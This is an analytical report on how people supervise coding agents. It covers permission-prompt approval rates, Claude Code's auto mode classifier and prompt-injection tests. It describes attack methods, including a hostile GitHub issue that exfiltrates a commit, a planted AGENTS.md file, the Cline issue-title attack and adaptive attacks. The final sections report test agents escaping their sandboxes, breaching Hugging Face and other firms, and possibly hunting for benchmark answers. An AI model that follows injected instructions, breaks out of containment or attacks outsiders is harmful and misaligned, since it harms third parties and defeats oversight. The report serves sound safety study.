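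Anthropic compares these figures with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Even the one-in-a-thousand turn is much shorter, at about 42 minutes. But METR's estimate is based on how long a person would take, not how long the agent runs, so the gap doesn't by itself show that users let agents work for only a fraction of the time they could manage.

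But the five hours are how long the work would take a person, while the 42 minutes are how long the model runs. If Claude needs 20 minutes for a task that would take a programmer five hours, METR's measure counts it as five hours and the turn data count it as 20 minutes. Turn length also varies with the speed of the model and the test suite, even when the agent does the same amount of work.

The conditions differ too. METR's estimate comes from tests in which the model works alone and its mistakes have no real consequences. A Claude Code turn ends as soon as Claude asks a question or the user interrupts, so a long job with five questions in it counts as six short turns. Users also choose the tasks, so if most people ask for small fixes, most turns will be short, however capable the model is.

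Anthropic makes several of these points itself but concludes that the two measures together suggest a "deployment overhang", meaning that users give models less latitude than the models can handle. Its better argument is that the longest turns grew steadily. If the models' abilities alone determined the length of these turns, it should have jumped with each new release.

Anthropic also reports that Claude's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. These users work for Claude's developer, and Claude judged which sessions succeeded. Interventions may have fallen because Claude made fewer mistakes, in which case the drop doesn't show that users had been supervising too closely before.

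### Safeguards on the public API

Anthropic analysed 998,481 tool calls from its public API, nearly half of them in software engineering. It found that 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

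Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds because they are probably too high. The researchers checked Claude's labels and found that it was nearly always right when it labeled a call as having no human involved, but that it sometimes saw involvement where there was none. For instance, a transcript can contain a person's words because the agent is moderating their message, not because they are directing it. But Anthropic may also have missed some oversight, since a customer can have staff review an agent's output later, where Anthropic can't see it.

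Under this definition, a safeguard counts whether or not it works, so an agent that must ask for approval has one even if its user approves every request without reading it.

The 0.8% is a share of calls, about 8,000 in the sample, so it doesn't measure how many agents or runs did something irreversible. If an agent edits 100 files and then emails a customer each time it runs, fewer than 1% of its calls are irreversible, but every run includes one. Long coding jobs with many file edits contribute more calls to the sample than short jobs do, which probably lowers the figure. Some of the riskiest actions may not have been real, because Anthropic couldn't tell live systems from security tests and simulations.

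Humans were also involved less often in more complex work, with a role in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, and 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Anthropic cited this pattern and the Claude Code data in arguing against rules that would require a human to approve every action, which it said would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer.

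### Approval rates and standing permissions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. It warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August, Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts and rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval before starting work.

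Neither approval rate by itself shows that users are careless, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly every command if nearly all of them were harmless test runs or file searches. To judge how well users review commands, we would need to know how many commands deserved a refusal and how many of those users refused. Anthropic agrees that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but considers a 97% approval rate high enough to suggest that many users approve by reflex.

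The comparison with plans shows that users don't approve everything Claude proposes. But users have many more reasons to reject a plan than a command. A safe plan may still solve the wrong problem or use a library the team dislikes, while there is little to object to in a command that runs the tests. The gap between 39% and 3% therefore reflects both how closely users pay attention and what they are reviewing.

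The 97% also covers only the prompts that still appeared. By August, many users had turned off at least some prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, and 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. As of June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one allow rule, which lets matching shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks.

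Many of these rules are much broader than they look. A developer might allow every command that starts with "python" so that the agent can rerun the date parser's tests. That rule also lets the agent run a Python script that deletes a folder or sends a file to a website. Anthropic says 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for Python or similar programs that allow nearly as much. It doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all active command-line users or only of those with a rule. Almost half of users had given up control over shell commands on the first interpretation, and about a quarter on the second.

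### Giving the decision to a classifier

Before auto mode, users who were tired of permission prompts could either set up a sandbox, which takes some configuring, or turn on bypass mode. Anthropic offered auto mode as an option between the two. At its launch in March, auto mode was available on Team plans, needed an administrator's approval and worked only with newer models, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026).

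In auto mode, the classifier checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. At launch, it treated the project's folder and its configured remote repositories as trusted, and everything else, including the company's own cloud storage, as external until someone listed it. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. Auto mode also sets aside allow rules as broad as the Python one, because they would let commands skip the classifier.

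The classifier gets some information that a permission prompt may not make obvious. It checks whether the destination is public or private before the agent pushes code, and what the repository contains before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved work. Inside Anthropic, the classifier stopped Claude from publishing a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive had failed.

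Auto mode became the default on individual and Team plans in August, while Enterprise and API customers still had to opt in. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by 12 November. Sessions started by a program and those set up to comply with US health-privacy law still began in Manual mode.

Anthropic has a commercial reason to favour the change. Its August post says auto mode makes it more practical to leave models built for long tasks, such as Claude Opus 5, running for hours. It also says business customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. The approval data, the experiment below and the comparison of flagged sessions all come from this post, which was written to show that auto mode is at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts.

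Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode's classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work to find actions it would wrongly allow. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The 7% isn't an estimate of how often auto mode fails in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to fool the classifier. Apollo withheld some of the attacks from Anthropic, and on those the new version caught about half of what the old one had missed, while missing about 2% of what the old one had caught. Anthropic also commissioned a separate test of prompt injection.

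### One dangerous command among many

To find out whether people notice a bad command, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company. The testers believed they were taking part in a coding study and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that the evaluation was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the prompt's text had changed.

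The testers refused the command 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode blocked the same commands 937 times (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of them stopped the command, and the rest of the table can be calculated from these totals.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
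| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Human review would have added little to the classifier here, since the testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he stresses the 11% that it missed.

Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early on, so fatigue can't be the main reason they missed them.

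The experiment also differed from real use. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, on code that wasn't theirs. They had no database to lose or customers to upset, and may have correctly assumed that the researchers wouldn't let them break anything. They also didn't know the project well enough to recognise which folders mattered. A developer who sees a command to delete her own company's data has more reason to stop and read it.

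People say their surroundings affect how careful they are. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment, and 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. The 13.6% may therefore understate how often people would catch such a command on a system they care about. But people who know they are being evaluated may try harder than usual, so the figure could also be an overestimate.

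The classifier's 89% catch rate means little without the share of harmless commands it blocked by mistake, since a classifier that blocked every command would score 100%. Anthropic's August post doesn't give that share for these sessions. It reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, included a refusal by the classifier, but not how many of those refusals were correct.

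### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of approval in real use, where users, unlike the testers, have a stake in the outcome. It used Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data with Anthropic. A model then rated each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Overwriting a scratch file would score 0 for severity, deleting rows from a live database 7, and leaking a company's entire source code 10.

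Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The share was also higher for manual sessions at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These rates cover only sessions that the safety systems had already flagged, so the share among all Claude Code sessions could be far lower. Anthropic doesn't say what fraction of sessions gets flagged or how many sessions were in each group. Without the group sizes, readers can't tell how much of the difference could be chance.

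Without the flagging rates, it is unclear which mode has more serious harm across all sessions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the safety systems flag one manual session in 1,000 and one auto-mode session in 300. Serious harm would then occur in about six of every 100,000 manual sessions and eight of every 100,000 auto-mode sessions, even though it is much rarer among flagged auto-mode sessions than among flagged manual ones. Flagging rates could plausibly differ in this way if, for example, a blocked action makes a session more likely to be flagged, which would add harmless sessions to the flagged auto-mode group.

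Users also chose their own mode, and those who picked auto mode may have differed in their projects, their experience or how carefully they set up their machines. They may also have used different models, since auto mode excluded older ones at launch. If newer models make fewer harmful mistakes, they account for some of auto mode's advantage. A fairer comparison would assign modes at random and count harm across all sessions. The flagged sessions do show that serious unrequested harm happened under both kinds of supervision, including in sessions where users were supposed to be approving the agent's actions.

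### Independent studies of approval

Researchers who don't sell agents have mostly had to rely on users' own accounts of what they do. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, where respondents could choose several answers, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers think the true share is probably higher. One interviewee said that checking everything defeats the purpose of going faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

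About three quarters of respondents (76.6%) also said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 56.1% said they would never grant administrator access. If they do behave this way, they could approve most requests overall and still make good decisions on the few dangerous ones. The tester experiment gives reason to doubt this, because most people in it approved a clearly dangerous command. However, they were in the kind of controlled setting in which respondents say they relax.

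The developers Wu and colleagues surveyed were less selective. Asked about seven types of action, 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools. These developers were therefore least likely to look closely at requests for network access, which sealed tests remove entirely.

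Developers who reviewed code carefully were not clearly more careful when approving the agent's actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Code review can't make up for this, because some harmful commands leave no trace in the code. Only 20% of the developers said they log or audit what their agents do.

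Among users who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The association remained when the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, both of which could affect how many problems they hear of and how many prompts they click through. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving without close review more often than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action.

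Both surveys rely on self-reports, and neither sample is representative. Wu and colleagues discarded 380 of their 583 submissions, most because people had answered too fast.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, directly observed how 113 people, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of emails and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve or reject every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach, over four times the catch rate of Anthropic's testers.

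The tasks in Yan's study were easier to supervise. There were at most 18 prompts, each described its action in plain words, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, which frequently reminded participants to stay alert. Anthropic's testers saw one bad command in a stream of technical prompts. Some of the out-of-bounds actions in Yan's study were also helpful, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of the participants who had to approve every action allowed. Refusing an action in that study often expressed a preference, while refusing the command in Anthropic's test would have stopped something dangerous.

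Yan's other two groups suggest that reducing the number of prompts isn't enough. In one, a model approved eight routine actions and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven that overreached. Participants still approved 46% of the overreaching actions. In the other, participants first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140 rules, saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, and blocked only about 40% of the overreaching actions. Yan added some participants to that group later without random assignment, so the exact gap is uncertain. A classifier that refers risky actions to the user still depends on the user to refuse them. Claude Code's auto mode depends less on the user because it blocks the action first.

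### Watching the work or clicking through

One interpretation is that experienced users have moved from approving each action to monitoring the work. They let routine commands run and watch the agent's overall direction. This would explain why interruptions rise along with auto-approval, why users reject so many plans, and why 57% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' study say they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. It would also be a sensible reason to write allow rules, since a user who plans to watch the work has little need for a prompt before each test run.

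On the other reading, people already approve out of habit, so turning off the prompts changes little. This explains why the testers' catch rate was low and fell in longer sessions, and why a third of Salerno and colleagues' respondents say they have become less careful. The monitoring account doesn't easily explain these results, because the testers saw a prompt describing the danger and still approved the action.

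The same developer may follow closely whether the agent is fixing the right bug but barely glance at the commands it uses. That would fit the reasons people give for interrupting, which mostly concern the direction of the work. It would also mean that monitoring protects against some failures much better than others. Someone watching the agent has time to notice that it is rewriting the calendar module and stop it, but a command that empties a shared database can finish before anyone has read it.

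In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who gave their agents more autonomy were also more likely to approve actions without close review, and no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. They may have compensated by watching the agent's work more closely, but the survey didn't compare this. Anthropic's February study doesn't resolve the question, because it counts interruptions without showing how many harmful actions they prevented or how many interruptions came too late.

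It is also unclear how well people supervise the larger decisions, which are where they focus according to the monitoring account. In the trial reported in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts used Claude Code for a realistic statistical analysis. The researchers randomly chose which option the agent would favour, and the analysts went with that option 86% of the time. Such choices often have more than one reasonable answer, so the analysts weren't necessarily wrong. But because the agent's preference was random, that much agreement suggests the agent was steering decisions the analysts were supposed to make.

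## Hostile content on the open internet

When an agent can read the web, strangers can write instructions for it to find, and even a well-behaved agent may follow them using the user's files and passwords. A permission prompt or a classifier therefore has to deal with these instructions as well as the agent's own mistakes.

### How a prompt injection does harm

A prompt injection harms the user only if four conditions are met. The agent must read text that an outsider wrote, and the model must treat part of it as an instruction. The agent must also have access to something valuable, such as private code or a live database, and be able to leak or change it.

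The misleading GitHub issue in OpenAI's example includes all four. Codex reads a stranger's issue and follows its request to run a script. Many honest bug reports include a step that looks similar. Codex has the user's latest commit in its container, and the script sends that commit to an outside server.

The second step is the hardest to prevent. The harness labels which parts of the prompt came from the user and which from a tool, but the model reads all of it as text and has to judge how much authority each part has. A rule against following any outside instruction would make the agent far less useful, because developers want it to follow installation guides and steps for reproducing a bug.

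| Step | What can interrupt it |
|---|---|
| The agent reads outside text | Closed network, allowlist, cached web search |
| The model treats it as an instruction | Safety training, warnings about suspicious text |
| The agent has access to something valuable | File sandbox, keeping passwords and keys away from the agent |
| The agent can send it out or change it | Closed network, limits on uploads, a person or classifier who reviews actions, review of the diff |

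For the second step, OpenAI trains its models to give the user's instructions priority over those in outside content. Anthropic also uses a detector that checks web pages, files and tool outputs for attempts to hijack Claude. If it finds one, it adds a warning to what the model reads. In both cases the model still decides whether to follow the attack, so the attack's wording can affect the outcome, whereas a network rule blocks the same addresses whatever the text says.

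Reviewers of individual actions work at the fourth step. Anthropic designed auto mode's classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Codex's equivalent is the second agent that reviews requests to go beyond the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that this agent doesn't review anything the sandbox already permits, so it never sees a harmful edit inside the project. It also sees relevant tool outputs, which can contain hostile text.

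### What remains with the network off

Cutting off an agent's network access blocks hostile web pages and the most direct way to send data out, but it doesn't remove malicious instructions already in the repository or its dependencies. An attacker could hide an instruction in the time-zone package that the date parser's tests need, and an offline agent might still read it.

NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a simulated attack of this kind on Codex with internet access turned off. The company's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, wrote a hostile library and made a small project depend on it. The library created an AGENTS.md file, which Codex reads for a project's standing instructions. Codex then added a five-minute delay to the user's program and didn't mention the change in its pull request summary.

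This attack didn't need a network connection, because the user would carry the harmful change out of the container by accepting the diff. A user who read only the summary would have missed the change. OpenAI acknowledged the report but concluded that the attack didn't significantly increase the risk that a compromised dependency already poses. NVIDIA accepts that a hostile library can run its own code, but in this attack the agent wrote the change into the user's own program, where it would remain after someone removed the library.

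Instruction files are an effective place to plant an attack because agents are supposed to obey them. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) planted attacks in these files and measured how often the agent carried out the attacker's action. Codex with GPT-5.4 did so in 63.3% of 30 cases, and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 13.3%. Both models are older than those in the products' mid-2026 tests.

### The 98% result from 2025

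In OpenAI's launch test, Codex ignored 98% of prompt injections. The test used codex-1, a version of the o3 model, in the product's offline environment. OpenAI's examples are mild. Some were meant to make the model stop working on its task, and others to make it do something specific later, such as giving "HACKED!" as its final answer.

Attacks like these are safe to run and easy to score, but they mostly test whether the model follows instructions it should ignore. They don't show whether it would send a password to a stranger. A model might be more likely to refuse a request for a password than one to print "HACKED!", or it might be less likely to refuse if the request looks like part of the job. OpenAI also didn't say how many attacks it used. The figure is now mainly of historical interest, since it comes from a 2025 model working offline.

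The UK AI Security Institute's *CodeIPI* is a later test that also runs in a container without a network. It comes closer to simulating theft by placing decoy secrets where the agent can find them. It has 35 tasks with injections and 10 harmless ones. The harmless tasks are included because an agent that treated every comment as an attack would score perfectly on the injection tasks but be useless in practice. In the results published in April 2026, no model raised a false alarm.

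### The Trajectory Labs comparison

In the most prominent comparison of current products, Trajectory Labs tested the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on 17 July 2026. Anthropic commissioned the test and published the results in its August post announcing auto mode as the default. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 attack scenarios, kept them from Anthropic, and ran each one 10 times. An attack counted as successful if the agent did something that would have caused irreversible harm outside a test, such as leaking sensitive data or helping with financial fraud.

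| Model and mode | Attacks that succeeded (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0 |
| Anthropic's latest models, bypass mode (average) | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex Auto-review | 5.83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex Full Access | 19.03 |

Each Claude model in auto mode resisted all 720 attempts, while 42 succeeded against Codex with Auto-review and 137 against Codex in Full Access mode, which removes the sandbox's limits. Auto-review thus reduced the number of successful attempts by more than two thirds compared with Full Access mode.

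Auto mode had far less to prevent, because fewer than one attack in 1,000 succeeded against the Claude models even without its classifier. The lack of any successes in 720 attempts is therefore mostly evidence about the models rather than the classifier. Those attempts also covered only 72 different scenarios, and the true success rate could be small but above zero.

Trajectory Labs optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that isn't in the results. Anthropic points out that every tested model therefore faced attacks it hadn't seen. But it also means nobody adjusted the attacks to get past the newer Claude models, the auto mode classifier or GPT-5.6 Sol.

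The browser tasks make it harder to apply the results to ordinary coding. OpenAI's models did worse on these tasks, and an agent repairing a date parser may never open a browser. Both agents used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs built, so the test left out the protections in OpenAI's and Anthropic's own browser extensions. Anthropic says the results should therefore be read as a measure of the underlying models, not of every safeguard a user might have. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the figures, which Anthropic acknowledges could change the results.

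OpenAI doesn't appear to have responded publicly to the test. It had published its own figures in April. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reported that the reviewer rejected 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections involving running hostile code, stealing secrets and uploading data. The figure was 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering were included, though the researchers often agreed with the reviewer that the actions it allowed weren't serious.

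Trajectory Labs' attacks succeeded more often than one would expect from OpenAI's 99.3% figure. If Auto-review had stopped 99.3% of the attacks that succeeded in Full Access mode, only about 0.1% of all attempts would have succeeded, instead of 5.83%. The results may differ because OpenAI's figure covers dangerous actions that someone had put in front of the reviewer, while an attack on the whole product can also succeed through actions that never reach the reviewer. Trajectory Labs' attacks may also have been harder to recognise. Trębacz and colleagues themselves found cases in which an attacker could mislead the reviewer, and they warn against treating it as a guarantee.

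Willison called for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's result. He was particularly worried about a package whose documentation includes an instruction to fetch a second, malicious package before running the tests. He doubted that any version of auto mode could stop this attack.

*AutoRedClaw*, an independent study, tested older models. Its standard prompt injections succeeded in 23.3% of cases against Codex with GPT-5.4 and 16.7% against Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5. If this test had 30 cases, like the study's other tests, the difference is two cases. Claude Code completed only 36.7% of users' tasks while under attack, compared with 70.0% for Codex, so some of its apparent safety may come from completing fewer tasks.

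### Attackers who adapt

All of these tests use a fixed set of attacks that were written in advance, which is useful for comparing products on the same material. A real attacker can install Claude Code or Codex, try an attack, see why it failed and change it. An adaptive test revises its attacks in the same way, so it shows how much effort it takes to find one that works.

*IterInject* (2026) measured the difference feedback makes to attacks on Claude Code, using nine goals that ranged from leaking information to changing files. A model that disguised each attack once, without feedback, fully succeeded on one goal, compared with five when it could revise the attack based on Claude Code's responses. Those five included all three goals that involved leaking information, but none of the three that required lasting changes to files. Nine goals are too few for a reliable success rate.

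People also adapt their attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models in coding and other tasks. To succeed, they had to make the agent do something harmful and hide it from the user. They succeeded against every model, in 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts. Even the lowest rate is about one success in 200 tries, which is little protection if attackers can easily try again. However, the contestants could see the whole conversation, an advantage that outsiders usually lack.

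In the contest, attacks that beat the most resistant models often worked on others, at rates of 44% to 81%, while attacks developed on weak models rarely worked on stronger ones. The Trajectory Labs comparison used attacks optimised against Opus 4.7, so it was a fairly easy test for Anthropic's newer models if they are more resistant than Opus 4.7.

Fixing a weakness can help an attacker find the next one. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) describes how Elad Meged, an engineer at Novee Security, repeatedly attacked an agent that Anthropic ran on its own public repository. Anthropic fixed each problem and paid him. Meged says each patch showed him where the limits now were and "exactly where to look next". In the last round, he could still obtain secrets without the agent contacting his servers. One check had approved a command because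 it looked safe, and another part of the system published the output by default. Neither decision was wrong by itself, so this type of leak is hard to catch by reviewing actions one at a time.

The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief*, from July 2026, comes closest to contradicting the Trajectory Labs result. The institute's researchers added misleading documentation and a disguised malicious program to a copy of an open-source library. They then asked Claude Code in auto mode and Codex in Auto-review mode to check the library for security problems, and both agents ran the program. One of the models they tricked was Sonnet 5, which had no failures in Trajectory Labs' test, though they ran it in slightly older versions of Claude Code than Trajectory Labs did. They had designed the attack for Claude Code, and it worked on Codex without changes. The brief shows that such an attack is possible,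 but not how often it would work.

In August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger attacked Opus 5 in auto mode. When asked to summarise a website, the agent ended up running the attacker's code. The Russian magazine Хакер, in *Исследователь обошел защиту Claude Code, попросив ИИ пересказать содержание сайта* (2026), reports that he tried three variants five times each and that they worked 60% to 80% of the time. With only 15 runs, the rate is very uncertain.

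Opus 5 had resisted all 720 attempts in Trajectory Labs' test, but Rehberger built his attack for this product and could keep changing it until it worked. His attack also worked differently, with a website that set up files so that a reasonable-looking action by the agent would run hostile code. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) accepts a reader's point that the website never got the model to follow a malicious instruction. A model could therefore ignore every injected instruction and still run the hostile code. In a few runs, Claude noticed the problem and tried to stop the malicious program, but auto mode blocked the clean-up.

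Anthropic closed Rehberger's report and did not treat his finding as a flaw. According to Хакер, the company told him that auto mode was a convenient way to assess risk automatically, not a complete security barrier. Anthropic's August post likewise says that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk, and recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. Rehberger recommends isolating the agent in a container or virtual machine and restricting its outgoing connections to limit the damage when it makes a wrong decision.

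### Attacks on people who use agents

People have also aimed prompt injections at working agents. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) collected 43 such attacks from GitHub and replayed them offline on five models, with simulated tools. Four models never carried out an injected instruction. The fifth, a small, fast model, did so about one time in five. It was most vulnerable when sorting new issues, especially if the attacker had forged the agent's verdict. Projects often choose small models for that job because the agent has to run on every new issue.

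The four clean results call for some caution because the researchers recorded only one response per attack, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave no answer in 16 of the 43 runs and Opus 5.5 in 22. An agent that doesn't answer hasn't obeyed the attacker, but this doesn't show that it can do the job safely. Deleting hidden comments before the model saw the text stopped every attack that had succeeded, but it also removed all the hidden instructions that projects had included for legitimate reasons.

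Sometimes the author of a trusted package is the attacker. In May 2026, the maintainer of jqwik, a testing library for Java, added an undisclosed instruction that told coding agents to delete all jqwik tests and code, so developers who used the library with an agent risked losing their own tests. According to the AI Now Institute, Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, but other agents didn't. An allowlist of reputable package sites would not have helped, because the library came from its real maintainer.

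The best-documented case with many victims involves Cline, an open-source coding agent. According to Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), someone used a stolen publishing key to release a tampered version of its command-line program on 17 February 2026. Installing or updating to this version also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays a security blog's report of about 4,000 downloads in the eight hours before Cline withdrew the release. Some downloads may have been automated or repeated, so the number of people affected could be lower.

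The same blog says the attacker got the key by writing an instruction in the title of a GitHub issue. Cline used an AI agent to sort new issues, and the agent treated the title as a command. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) had reported this weakness and found that anyone with a GitHub account could have exploited it between 21 December 2025 and 9 February 2026. Khan says in a statement collected by the AI Incident Database that he tested it on a copy of Cline's repository, not the original. If the attacker stole the key this way, the key still worked eight days after that period ended.

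Cline's issue-sorting agent had read the hostile text, and it had access to the project's release process. Developers who installed the tampered version therefore had vulnerable computers too, even if their own agents had never read a hostile page.

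## When test agents reached the real internet

Coding agents have also attacked outsiders without anyone tricking them into it. In 2026, several organisations found that agents in their hacking tests had targeted people and companies that had no part in the tests. In these tests, an agent gets a fictional scenario and must break into a target machine to retrieve a hidden flag. OpenAI had closed off its test environment, but its agents found a way out. Anthropic thought its tests were offline, but they were connected to the internet. The UK's AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose.

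### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing several models with reduced safeguards. The blogger Dubach says the agents had no direct internet access but could use a package server. They found a previously unknown flaw in that server and used it to reach the internet. OpenAI says the agents also communicated through unauthorised channels and entered other companies' systems. It attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

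On 11 July, the agents reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The company cut off their access on 13 July, and its report lists 17,613 actions. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to ExploitGym, the benchmark they were taking, which would make this an extreme case of answer lookup. However, Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that a later edit to the published accounts replaced the stronger wording about answer keys with a more cautious statement, so the motive is less certain than Fortune's report suggests.

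On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were behind the breach, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI could have acted sooner. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents used the package server to communicate with one another in May and compromised it in early July, causing an outage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

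### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 test runs and reports that three Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found runs that its first search had missed, including a fourth incident from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. In a longer assessment published in September, Anthropic counts seven runs across the four incidents, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

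All four incidents happened in tests built by Irregular, an outside company that Anthropic uses for hacking evaluations. Claude was told in every prompt that it had no internet access, but the connection was open because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies. None of the prompts specified which systems Claude was allowed to target.

Claude Opus 4.7 spent most of a test run failing to break into a fictional company. It then found a real company with almost the same name, downloaded its user data and deleted a user's account. Agents in three other runs of the test attacked the same real company. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on the public Python package index so that its fictional target would install it. Fifteen outside systems installed it instead. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security vendors that check new packages. The model used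 credentials from one of these systems to enter the vendor's live database.

The other two incidents began when the agent lost its target. In one, the test environment automatically shut down the target machine after 24 hours, and an internal research model then broke into neighbouring systems that belonged to strangers. In the other, an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to give up. The command for ending the task didn't work because of a fault in Anthropic's harness. The agent tried to stop seven more times, but the run continued and it eventually broke into a third party's machine.

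Nobody intervened at the time. The package index's automatic checks removed the malicious package within about an hour, but Anthropic learned of the incidents only from its own review. The two organisations it had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed the intrusions either.

OpenAI has mentioned incidents involving AISI and Irregular that it says were separate from the Hugging Face attack. According to Digital Health Insights, Meta disclosed in early August that one of its models had breached an outside company during a test.

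### How the models read the evidence

Evaluation awareness is a model's judgment, right or wrong, that it is being tested. The Claude models correctly judged that they were in a test, but they were wrong, in different ways, about where it ended.

Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be an unacceptable attack. It then decided that the internet it could see was simulated, partly because the systems' clocks showed 2026. After that, it interpreted new evidence to fit that conclusion. When security scanners installed its package, for example, it treated them as scripted characters in the exercise.

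To test whether the model could recognize outputs from real systems, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from that run, one at a time and without the run's history. The copies classified 79% of them as probably coming from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly identified only about 1% that way.

Anthropic also replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan. The model said the target might be real in about 11% of replays, and in 88% when Anthropic added signs of a real system, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without them. When Anthropic inserted a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet, the model never continued by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

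Opus 4.7 correctly identified the company as real in 89% of its answers to follow-up questions, but it wrongly treated anything it could reach as part of the exercise, and therefore as permitted. In replays, it acted against the company's site about 69% of the time. Adding a record that showed an established business barely changed the rate (67%). A notice on the site that access wasn't permitted cut it to 23%, and almost all of those cases involved only reading. A note in the user's message forbidding access cut it to zero.

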